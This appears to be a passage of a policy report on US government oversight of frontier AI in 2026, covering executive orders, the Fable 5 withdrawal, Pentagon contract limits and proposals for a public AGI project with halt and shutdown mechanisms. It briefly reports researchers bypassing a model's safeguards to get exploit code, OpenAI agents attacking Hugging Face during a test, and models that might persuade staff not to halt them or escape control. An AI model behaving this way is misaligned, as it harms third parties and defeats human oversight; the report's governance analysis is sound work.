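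Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI on 21 May but called off the signing, saying he did not want to get in the way of the American lead. Before cancelling, he had reportedly heard from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). On 2 June he signed a scaled-back version, which imposed no new mandatory regulations, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026).

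Executive Order 14,409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), has the director of the National Security Agency decide, with the help of a classified test, whether a model is good enough at cyberattacks to count as a "covered frontier model". The developer of a covered model may then let the government examine it for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners. Under Section 3(c), nothing in Section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, or any other compulsory permission, for developing or releasing a model.

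Section 3(c) only prevents officials from reading a licensing power into the order. Section 5 preserves every power agencies already had under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

The review also misses some of the most important dangers. It tests only cyber skills, so it would not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking. It comes before release, so a developer can train a dangerous model and use it internally without review. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were part of an internal test. Developers can also decline to take part, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out. The order does not mention CAISI, the government's most experienced tester of these models, an omission that Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026)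 highlighted.

### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected cyber defenders. Three days later, the US government sent Anthropic a letter barring every foreign national from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone that evening.

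The government has not published the letter, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concludes that it most likely rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That law lets the Commerce Department privately "inform" a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters to firms selling chip-making equipment to China. Export law also treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, so the order could cover foreign engineers in Anthropic's offices. Just Security calls the order's breadth unprecedented.

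The concern came from researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. They had found a way to phrase requests that got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic objected on the day of the order that the technique was narrow and that other public models could find the same flaws. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) warned that recalling a model on such evidence would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government treated every developer the same way. The company said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law.

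Anthropic later tested its claim and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tried could write the same exploit, including Haiku 4.5, its small, cheap model from the previous year. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but anyone with access to the models and the Amazon report could repeat the test. If the result is right, the order responded to a danger that other models on the market already posed, and it left those models available.

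The government never publicly explained its side, but there is a reasonable case for acting before it knew the full risk. Only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using the best hacking tool yet built, and researchers had bypassed part of them within three days. Officials could not know that evening whether the same method would unlock anything more dangerous, and they could reverse the order if it didn't. By contrast, the Federal Aviation Administration waited for more data after the second 737 MAX crash and was among the last regulators to ground the aircraft.

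Over the next two weeks Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also rejects more harmless coding requests than before. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong. On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Four days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his post, which cited a new evaluation of the risk that the models would end up in the wrong hands. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

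Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to models and safeguards, staff to work alongside its testers, and significant computing power for its research. These promises may do more for safety than the classifier, which mostly blocks something that weaker models will do anyway. But the company made them while it was trying to get its product back, and outsiders can't tell which promises the government required.

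### The delay that nobody ordered

While Fable 5 was still offline, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked a developer to restrict a model before its launch.

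OpenAI agreed, and began a limited preview on 26 June. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that the company sent the government the names of proposed customers and received feedback on them. The government obtained a delay that OpenAI's own safety framework did not call for, since the company had already judged that the model did not reach the framework's "critical" level for cyberattacks. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to making this kind of access process the long-term default, saying that it keeps the best tools from the developers, businesses and cyber defenders who need them.

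OpenAI released GPT 5.6 to everyone on 9 July, after CAISI had tested it. A source told reporters that the administration had approved the release. A White House official denied this, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026).

The official was technically right, because the request had no legal force. But less than two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had forced a rival to withdraw its best product by sending it a letter that gave no details. A company that refused the request would have had good reason to expect a similar letter. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab has called the practice a "backdoor licensing regime", and Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, has called it an informal licensing regime without consistent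 rules.

The lack of rules affects safety as well as fairness. An aircraft manufacturer knows what the regulator will test and can design for it. An AI developer in June 2026 could not know which finding would trigger an order, and might reasonably decide it was safer not to share awkward test results. Officials can also approve a dangerous model without giving reasons, just as they can block one.

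### An accord, a task force and three bills

After the summer's incidents, the White House chose agreement over regulation. On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026) describes as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Vice President JD Vance presented it as proof that working with the companies was better than regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Days later, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to keep America in the lead, as ABC News reported in *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). The force is also responsible for following up the safety accord.

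The task force, under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, agreed its first deadlines with the companies on 3 December. By the end of the month, each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor monitoring the safety of its models, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that company board reviews and standards for controlling models follow in January. The accord is not binding, and a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty.

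Each company will choose and pay its own auditor, so an auditor that reports too many problems may lose the contract. Boeing's in-house reviewers had a similar weakness. Inspectors from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations avoided it because the whole nuclear industry paid them and no single plant could dismiss them. The task force could copy that by collecting a fee from all six companies and assigning the auditors itself.

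Congress had passed nothing by early December. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. That month Senate negotiators drafted a bill with a duty of care for developers and a power to block unsafe models, in exchange for overriding state AI laws, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported. The three main bills of December would leave stronger state laws in place. All three would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

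| Bill | Who tests the models | Rule for release | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet federal safety standards | Can limit how fast capabilities grow; makes developers liable for their models' unintended actions |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Government approval before release | A full licensing system |
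| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Government can block a dangerous model | No binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that covers dangers inside the laboratory. Evaluators would test models before a company used them internally. The regulator could also require a set level of human oversight, and Hashim and colleagues think this power would let it ban fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary's emergency powers to halt work would begin almost at once, but most other provisions would take 18 months to start. At the pace of Gan's racing model, laboratories would have finished by then.

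The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, and the other two bills have none. Democrats take control of Congress in January, which improves the chances of a vote, but Trump could still veto a bill that conflicts with his preference for voluntary agreements.

All three bills give the job to the Commerce Department, whose main purpose is to help American business grow and export. This is a weaker version of the Atomic Energy Commission's double role, since the department neither builds AI nor runs the companies, but its head would still answer for both the industry's sales and its safety.

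European law has gone further. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue if it refuses. Unlike the June letter, the act states the grounds for this publicly. The Commission has no data centres or laboratories of its own at stake, but it depends on American companies for most of the frontier models that Europeans use. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with developers and cannot block a model. Chinese regulators check chatbots for political content as well as safety before the public can use them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares American state laws with rules abroad, finds some agreement on requiring developers to write and publish safety frameworks. A published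 framework helps outsiders notice when a company breaks its own rules, but it does not let them stop the work.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government that uses AI for war or intelligence may want a developer to remove restrictions. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without a human.

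In January 2026 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. In late February he gave Anthropic until the 27th to drop its two limits. If it refused, he threatened to label it a supply-chain risk, a term meant for suppliers that an enemy could use for sabotage, or to compel it to cooperate under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law. Amodei refused, and noted that one threat treated Claude as a danger to the country and the other as essential.

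On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain label. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours. It said it had kept similar limits, but its contract allowed all lawful purposes and relied largely on existing law and policy to rule out other uses.

Anthropic sued in March. On March 26, a federal judge in California suspended the government's measures, finding that they were probably retaliation for the company's public criticism, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation under a different law. When the Commerce Department ordered Fable 5 offline in June, Just Security noted that some observers suspected the February dispute had made Anthropic a target. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called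 the settlement that followed a "fragile truce". Anthropic still signed the September accord with the president, who had earlier told agencies to stop using its products.

The Pentagon had a serious argument. Its officials said that they did not intend to do either of the things Anthropic ruled out, that the law already restricted both, and that a supplier should not be able to veto military operations. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. Hart and colleagues make a related argument for public control of armed forces.

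But the law on both uses is loose. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force without defining them, and agencies can lawfully buy large amounts of data about Americans from commercial brokers. Anthropic's limits were stricter than the law, and the government punished the company for keeping them.

NASA could choose not to rely on Starliner because it had a second spacecraft. The Pentagon, however, turned to a second supplier to avoid a restriction. Competition between developers makes it easier for a customer to insist on safety or to avoid it. One developer's limits therefore protect people only if its rivals keep the same limits or the law requires them.

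Within four months, the state also punished Anthropic both for restricting Claude too much, in February, and for restricting it too little, in June. Officials wanted strong safeguards against foreigners and criminals, but none that bound the state. A memorandum that Trump issued on 5 June, a week before the Fable 5 order, fits this pattern. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directed the national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff, while requiring that the systems be reliable and controllable. If the state had been running the project, there would have been no contract to contain Anthropic's limits and no outside party to refuse the state's demands.

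| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | GPT-5.6, June–July 2026 | Military limits on Claude, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who raised the concern | Researchers at Amazon | White House offices | Anthropic |
| Who had the power to stop | Commerce Department and Anthropic | OpenAI formally; the government in practice | Anthropic, for its own model only |
| Did they answer for the schedule? | Commerce did not, Anthropic did | OpenAI did, the government did not | Anthropic did, and lost the contract |
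| What happened to the work | Withdrawn for up to 19 days, with a new filter | General release delayed 13 days | Moved to another supplier |
| What forced the outcome | A government order | A request, soon after that order | The Pentagon's refusal to accept the limits |

### The Genesis Mission

The government's own AI programme, the Genesis Mission, is much smaller than the companies' programmes. Trump founded it by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order told the Energy Department to combine federal scientific data, its national laboratories' supercomputers and AI models into one research platform. The department was to identify at least 20 scientific and technical challenges within 60 days and show the platform working on at least one of them within 270 days.

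The Genesis Mission is a $5 billion programme, and company contributions to its consortium come to $2.4 billion. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the first 24 organisations to sign agreements with the US Department of Energy. The programme's $5 billion is about a tenth of what OpenAI has committed to computing power for 2026.

The order calls for "scientific foundation models", which learn from data on subjects such as materials, fusion or proteins, and for AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research. Frontier models, the general-purpose systems at the limit of what is possible, come from the companies instead. The Energy Department can decide what to use them for, but not how their developers train them or when they release them.

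The founding order requires the platform to meet federal rules on classification, cybersecurity and supply chains, and requires outside users to pass vetting. These safeguards protect the research from theft and espionage. The department must also report every year to the president, through the White House science adviser and the budget office, on the platform's progress, partnerships and results. The order does not require a test for dangerous capabilities, set a threshold at which work must stop, or name an outside body to review the risks the research may pose to the public.

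This is probably a small gap for most of the programme, since a model that predicts the strength of an alloy is unlikely to hurt anyone. It matters more for the automated laboratories, because an AI agent that can order, mix and test chemicals could cause harm that a chatbot could only describe. The order had the department review which of its sites could let AI direct physical experiments. The department's general safety directives for its laboratories would cover that work, but they are among the rules it began to cut back in August 2026. Its laboratory contractors would run the experiments, while the Energy Secretary would be responsible for both the programme's results and its safety.

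### Public shares in private companies

A government could also own shares in the companies. The 2026 proposals for public shareholdings in AI developers, none of which has been adopted, range from OpenAI's 5% to the 50% that Senator Bernie Sanders has called for. Trump has also discussed the idea publicly. Supporters mostly want the public to share in the profits, and this kind of ownership would not necessarily give the government any control.

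The government's stake in Intel shows how wide that gap can be. In August 2025 the government converted $8.9 billion in grants into just under 10% of the chipmaker. It took no board seat and agreed to vote its shares with the board on most shareholder questions, so it can rarely use them to overrule the board. A 5% stake in OpenAI on the same terms would not have let the government delay GPT-5.6.

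A share of the profits would also give the Treasury a stronger interest in rapid AI development, although the effect depends on the size of the stake. The federal government already takes 21% of corporate profits in tax. If a company paid the full rate and distributed the rest, a 5% shareholding would raise the government's share to about 25%, and a 50% shareholding would raise it to about 60%. A small stake would therefore add little to the government's financial interest. But politicians can see a share price every day and take credit when it rises, which they cannot do with tax receipts. Most frontier developers have little profit to tax yet, so the value of a stake would depend on how fast investors expect them to grow, and a safety pause would reduce that value immediately.

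The US government has already traded a security restriction for revenue. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a powerful AI chip, to China if the government received 25% of the sales. The money may not have decided the matter, since officials also wanted, among other reasons, to keep Chinese firms dependent on American hardware. But because the government now earns more with each chip sold, it has less reason to restore the ban.

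Government ownership could also favor safety, for two reasons. A government would bear much of the cost of an AI disaster, which private shareholders can largely avoid, so it has more reason to accept a lower profit in return for safety. And a public fund that held equal stakes in all the American developers would lose less when one of them slowed down. Suppose a pause costs one company $20 billion in value and its American rivals gain $15 billion of that. A shareholder in that company alone bears a share of the full $20 billion loss, while the fund bears a share of the net $5 billion loss. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this is like lowering the enmity between teams, which makes them safer. But it would not reduce competition from a foreign rival in which the fund had no shares, and a fund without votes could not act on its interest.

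When the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought US Steel in June 2025, the US government received a single "golden share" that carries no right to profits but lets the president block certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh or shifting production abroad. The Intel deal did the reverse, giving the government a financial stake but little control. A golden share in an AI company could carry a veto over the release of a dangerous model without giving the Treasury a financial interest in releasing it quickly. But the US Steel veto belongs to the president, and a president with a similar veto over AI releases could use it to punish a company for refusing a military contract, or leave it unused when a rival was close behind.

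## Expert interviews, forecasts and rival proposals for a public AI project

If only the president can veto dangerous models, the veto protects nobody when the president chooses not to use it. Some researchers have therefore tried to design a public AI project that other people could also stop. No such project exists, so the evidence consists of interviews, historical comparisons and argument.

### A project that any employee could halt

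*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends ways the US government could make a single AGI project of its own less dangerous, without taking a position on whether it should run one. The recommendations draw on semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. The paper does not state how many experts took part, who they were or what they were asked, so readers cannot tell which recommendations most of them supported or whether anyone objected. It presents one researcher's design, informed by expert advice, and does not measure expert opinion.

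An emergency halt would work like this:

1. An employee who suspects an extreme and imminent danger, however junior, tells a designated contact, who halts the training run. Senior staff take turns as the contact. They have no dealings with the model during their turn, so that it cannot talk them out of stopping.
2. Within about an hour, the employee justifies the halt to the project's compliance and risk-monitoring teams.
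3. If the threat looks credible, the board and a senior official in the executive branch hear about it within several more hours.
4. The board decides whether to extend the halt. Resuming takes a supermajority, a share of the votes well above half.

Toyota gives its production workers a similar power to stop the line. A saboteur in an AI project could abuse this power, which is one reason longer halts need more senior approval. Hastings-Woodhouse considers a weaker version in which employees could only request a halt, but this might be too slow if a model could escape control within hours.

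The board would also vote at four checkpoints: before pretraining, after pretraining, before anyone uses the model inside the project, and before the model receives new permissions. Each time, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the next step is safe enough. On a five-member board with a two-thirds rule, four members would have to vote yes, so two could block the next step. Work would stop if the board deadlocked.

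Between votes, staff would report on dangerous capabilities every few months, whenever a capability on a fixed list appeared, and whenever effective computing power, which rises with better algorithms as well as more chips, grew by a set factor. When Hastings-Woodhouse compared the companies' own frameworks, that factor was 2 for OpenAI, 4 for Anthropic and 6 for Google DeepMind. A hundredfold increase would therefore trigger six reports under OpenAI's rule, three under Anthropic's and two under Google DeepMind's.

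One proposal would let an employee who disagrees with a decision take the dispute to three people outside their chain of command, through a representative who keeps their name secret, and appeal the outcome. It is modeled on a procedure at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Morton Thiokol's engineers had no such procedure in 1986, when the managers who heard their objections to launching the space shuttle Challenger also voted on whether to recommend the launch.

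Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet write a convincing safety case for models far more capable than today's, so a project that followed these rules would probably have to pause, perhaps for a long time. A government that had started the project to reach AGI before China would have a strong reason to relax the rules.

### Whether a president could overrule the board

In this design, Congress gives the board its powers by law. The president can order a halt but not a restart, though a president who wanted a restart could try to change the board's membership. Hastings-Woodhouse would have the president appoint its members and the Senate confirm them, as with the NRC and the safety board for the nuclear weapons laboratories. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed an NRC commissioner, Christopher Hanson, without giving a cause. The weapons laboratories' board lost its quorum the same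 year.

An AI board without a quorum could not approve the next step, so leaving seats empty would stall the project. That would give the president a reason to fill them with people likely to vote yes. The president could also claim an emergency and order the staff to continue. The contact who carries out halts would probably be a government employee or contractor, and might find such an order hard to refuse.

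The law would still make an override harder to hide. A president would have to dismiss members or defy a statute, and Congress, the courts or the staff could object to either. At NASA, by contrast, a manager could set aside a warning by not passing it on. But the law's protection depends on outsiders knowing about the dispute, and secrecy can prevent that. Harry Truman, for example, learned what the Manhattan Project was making only after he became president.

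Hastings-Woodhouse's study largely leaves out the danger of concentrated power. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson focus on it in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), where they ask what would stop a central project from ignoring the checks on it once it had become hugely powerful. The halt rules are a good safeguard against hurried managers but a poor one against a president determined to ignore them.

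### How often Washington has controlled new technology

Forecasters often start from a base rate, which is how often something has happened in similar cases. To estimate the chance that the US government will control the first AGI, one researcher used a list of important technologies from 1880 to 2023 that Bill Anderson-Samways had compiled. The government counted as in control if it could take at least half of the important decisions just before the technology first succeeded. The car scored 0 and the first synthetic virus scored 1. The electronic computer scored a third, because several developers shared the credit. Such fractions explain the decimals in the totals:

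| Technologies | Number | Under US government control | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 27.5 | 7.7 | 28% |
| From the world wars and the Cold War | 15.5 | 5.4 | 35% |
| From peacetime | 12 | 2.3 | 19% |
| Costing over $1 billion, scaled to today's economy | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| Cheaper | 19.5 | 4.7 | 24% |

Frontier AI belongs with the costly technologies, but eight cases are weak evidence. The 95% confidence interval for three out of eight runs from about 9% to 76%. If cost made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear about 40% of the time. Recoding one of those three cases would reduce the share to 25%, almost the same as for the cheaper technologies. The researcher who made the estimates calls them exploratory.

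The coding also involves judgement. The Manhattan Project counts as work by government employees, although companies and a university ran its sites. But an early computer built at a university under an Army contract counts as contractors' work. The list omits the gene-editing tool CRISPR and the F-35 fighter.

A more basic problem is that the list records who controlled a technology when it first worked. Private companies already lead in AI in 2026, and the list was not designed to show how often a government takes over work that private firms are doing well. It also does not show whether government control made any of the technologies safer.

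### Forecasts and opinion polls

In the chapter "IV. The Project" of *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected alarming demonstrations, perhaps of AI hacking critical systems, to frighten Washington into action. He expected AI companies to then merge more or less voluntarily, through defence contracts or a joint venture.

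Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, thought nationalisation very unlikely because buying the companies at market value would cost trillions, taking them without payment would provoke lawsuits, and the US government had not run anything similar for decades. Other researchers predicted "soft nationalisation", a gradual increase in government power over firms that stay private.

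By December 2026, the alarming demonstrations had happened, including the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. But the government had responded with temporary and voluntary measures, and no companies had merged. The gradual forecast has therefore been more accurate so far, although Aschenbrenner's has up to two years left to run.

Voters now see big technology companies as a greater threat to the country's future than big government, by 52% to 47%, according to Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*. In 2019, 58% chose big government and 35% chose big technology companies. In a survey of 1,690 adults by the polling firm Verasight, 69% supported making AI companies transfer half of their shares to a public fund, as The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* reported. Support was 64% when the question linked the plan to Senator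 Bernie Sanders, according to TechRadar.

In the same survey, 81% wanted the government to be able to block AI systems it considers too risky, and 89% wanted companies to disclose their internal safety tests, according to InvestmentNews' *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry’s economic benefits grows*. Neither result shows support for a state-run project. People who want a share of the profits may not want officials deciding which models to train. In July, Verasight offered 1,000 adults seven AI policies. The most popular, at 40%, was a tax on AI companies and data centres to pay everyone a dividend, while only 9% chose doing nothing, according to Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026).

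### One national project

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. A board that could delay the work for months would conflict with the aim of winning that race.

Aschenbrenner argues that a national project would be safer because competing companies cannot give up their lead to work on safety, while a single project could. He also argues that private firms cannot stop Chinese spies from stealing their models, and that thieves would have no reason to keep the safeguards. He thinks regulation would be too slow, because very rapid progress in AI would force new decisions every week. He would rather leave those decisions to officials under a constitution that has kept the armed forces in check than to chief executives, and he says the companies' special governance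 structures collapsed the first time they were tested.

The best objection to a government project comes from one of Aschenbrenner's own examples. The project's staff see ambiguous warning signs and consider delaying the next training run by three months, but then learn that China has stolen their model and is racing ahead. A project the government had created to win that race would be under enormous pressure to continue. He is not confident that officials would handle such a choice well. He suggests that the Senate confirm the project's leaders, and concedes that hardly anyone has worked out what other checks the project would need.

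In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Matt Chessen, a former diplomat, and Craig Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, prefer the Apollo programme as a model. They argue that secrecy would destroy public trust in AI, as the association with weapons destroyed trust in nuclear power, and would push China into a military race. Their programme would be open and civilian, and would fund safety research, education, shared data, energy and alternative approaches to AI.

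Openness would help outsiders find mistakes, as it did when CERN published its safety review. But the proposal gives nobody a new power to stop a company's training run. The original Apollo program was also a race, and its openness did not lead anyone to act on the warnings before the 1967 fire.

In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) wants the state to take AI companies without paying for them. He treats AI as a weapon of mass destruction that the public must control, and finds it absurd to leave it with people who think it may kill everyone. He cites an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance of that within a decade above 10%. Ackerman says Anthropic supports a bill that would let regulators block a model only if it might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

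Ackerman would use the Defense Production Act, but Belfield points out that the act mainly makes companies fill government orders first. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that, read literally, it might let a president direct scarce chips to a government project, which would stop rival training without a seizure, though lawyers dispute this. In 1952 the Supreme Court blocked President Truman's seizure of the steel mills, and the Constitution requires the government to compensate owners for property it takes. Even a lawful seizure would have a serious drawback for safety, because a state-owned developer could not refuse demands like those the Pentagon made of Anthropic.

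### Sharing control with allies or investors

Belfield proposes a public-private partnership between the United States, its allies and AI companies. It would buy the newest AI chips and train one frontier model as a pilot. If that went well, it would scale up and gradually absorb the private projects. Private training would remain legal, but chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first and to other developers a generation later.

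Belfield ranks three ways to run such a project on seven qualities, with 1 as the best:

| Quality | Private | National | Allied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Avoids a race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The rankings are his own judgement. The private and national projects each total 16 and the allied project totals 10, but adding the ranks assumes that all seven qualities matter equally. Feasibility, on which the allied project ranks last, deserves more than one-seventh of the weight because a project that cannot happen cannot protect anyone.

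He argues that a joint project would be safer because its long lead would reduce the need to hurry, and because its leaders would have to show evidence to partners, who would notice a secret training run. But he expects Washington to keep the final decision and only consult the others. Their main influence would be the threat to leave, which would be serious coming from the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea because the chip industry depends on what they supply.

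Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* outlines a treaty that gives partners more power. The United States would have 52% of the votes and the other eight founding members 15% between them, so together they would just reach the two-thirds needed for major decisions such as releasing a model. Members would ban frontier training outside the project, whereas SEMATECH's members kept their own laboratories. Leaders of all the founding states would have access to switches that could shut down the project's data centres. The author doubts that Washington would accept the switches and has become more hesitant about the idea, partly because ordinary commercial incentives now seem more likely to make AI follow its developers' intentions.

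In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who also worked on the racing model, proposes keeping AI companies private but letting people and governments worldwide buy shares in them, with a limit of perhaps 20% for any one country. The host government could block an unsafe product or halt development until a company met safety standards, but it would promise not to nationalise the company. Bostrom argues that rivals with a stake in the project would have less reason to race or sabotage it. He also trusts established property law more than a new institution, and he points out that a US national project would exclude 95.8% of the world's population from ownership.

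Bostrom admits that a company with close competitors would have less room to pause, and that ordinary regulation could not keep up with very fast progress. He wants wealthy and powerful people to hold shares so that they will resist a seizure, but he does not resolve the problem that they would also lose money from a safety pause and could use the same influence to resist it.

Under one of his technical proposals, several countries would each hold a cryptographic key, and the data centres would run only while enough of those countries kept sending approval. He proposes this to protect investors from expropriation, but a group of worried governments could also use it to stop a dangerous training run.

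### Several companies under government rules

Hadshar and Davidson think merging the Western projects would probably do more harm than good, though they stress their uncertainty. A merger would end racing between Western companies, but China might respond by merging its own projects, spending more and trying harder to steal models. A merger would also leave no rival developer with the expertise and motive to expose wrongdoing, and would make it easier for a small group to use the AI to seize power. They suggest keeping several companies and requiring them to get a central body's approval before training much more capable models.

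Their plan depends on good regulation, which they acknowledge is hard in such a young field. Two years later, Congress has still not created an approval body. They also put the chance of a catastrophe from AI that escapes control below 10%, which is lower than many other researchers' estimates, and say that a much higher risk could change their conclusion.

The researchers who predict soft nationalisation, without recommending it, list thirteen groups of powers that officials might use, starting with reporting rules and inspectors inside the companies. Stronger powers include approving large training runs and taking seats on company boards. The government could increase its control as evidence of danger grew, without the upheaval of a takeover. But powers added this way may not form a coherent safety system. Officials choose them mainly for national security, and can use them to demand fewer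 safeguards as well as more.

Adam Thierer rejects every kind of government ownership in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets. He argues that officials with a stake in AI would start choosing which firms and technical approaches succeed. He would address the risks through taxes or regulations that apply to everyone. The main objection to his proposal is that companies would still have a reason to race.

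### Disputes about facts and disputes about trust

Evidence could settle some of these disagreements. Whether one American project would race less depends on how much it lengthened the lead and how China responded. Belfield expects a longer lead to ease the pressure, while Hadshar and Davidson expect China to speed up. The racing model can support either view, depending on the numbers used. Evidence could also show whether private companies can protect their models. In 2024 Belfield cited an assessment by RAND, a research organisation, that no AI company had reached the third of its five security levels, the one that should stop most criminal gangs. If AI improves over a decade instead of a year, regulators may have time to catch up.

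Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. If it became certain that China would not speed up, Hadshar and Davidson would lose one argument against a merger but would still fear a small group with unchecked power. Ackerman would still want the companies taken out of private hands, and Thierer would still oppose state involvement in them.

| Proposal | Who could stop a training run | Whom people would have to trust |
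|---|---|---|
| Central project with a safety board | Any employee briefly; the board or the president for longer | The president who appoints the board |
| Aschenbrenner's national project | The president and the project's leaders | Officials, Congress and the courts |
| Apollo-style programme | Mainly the companies | Company managers, under public scrutiny |
| Nationalisation without payment | The government | Whoever wins the next election |
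| Allied partnership | Washington, after consulting its partners | Washington, and allies willing to leave |
| International project | Founding states, through shutdown switches | Nine governments |
| Open global investment | The company and its host government | Shareholders and regulators |
| Several regulated companies | Each company; an approval body before training | Regulators, and rivals who watch each other |
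| Gradual control | Each company, and agencies with the legal power | Officials who choose powers case by case |
| No state ownership or control | Each company | Company managers, customers and general law |

Experts agree much more about what a careful developer should do than about who should own it. In a 2023 survey of leading specialists from AI companies, universities and civil society, 98% supported risk assessments before release and outside audits. But only 51 of the 92 people invited replied, and they could endorse a safety practice without committing to follow it. Surveys and interviews can't show whether a company or a president would respect a stop rule when a rival was three months behind. The nearest evidence on that is how officials have treated the nuclear safety board.

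The answers also depend on who counts as an expert. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI specialists in which most had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk, and those who knew them judged the danger differently from the rest. Hastings-Woodhouse would choose board members for their knowledge of such risks, including people from independent safety organisations. Such a board would probably stop the project more often than a board of ordinary machine-learning researchers, and the president would decide which kind to appoint.
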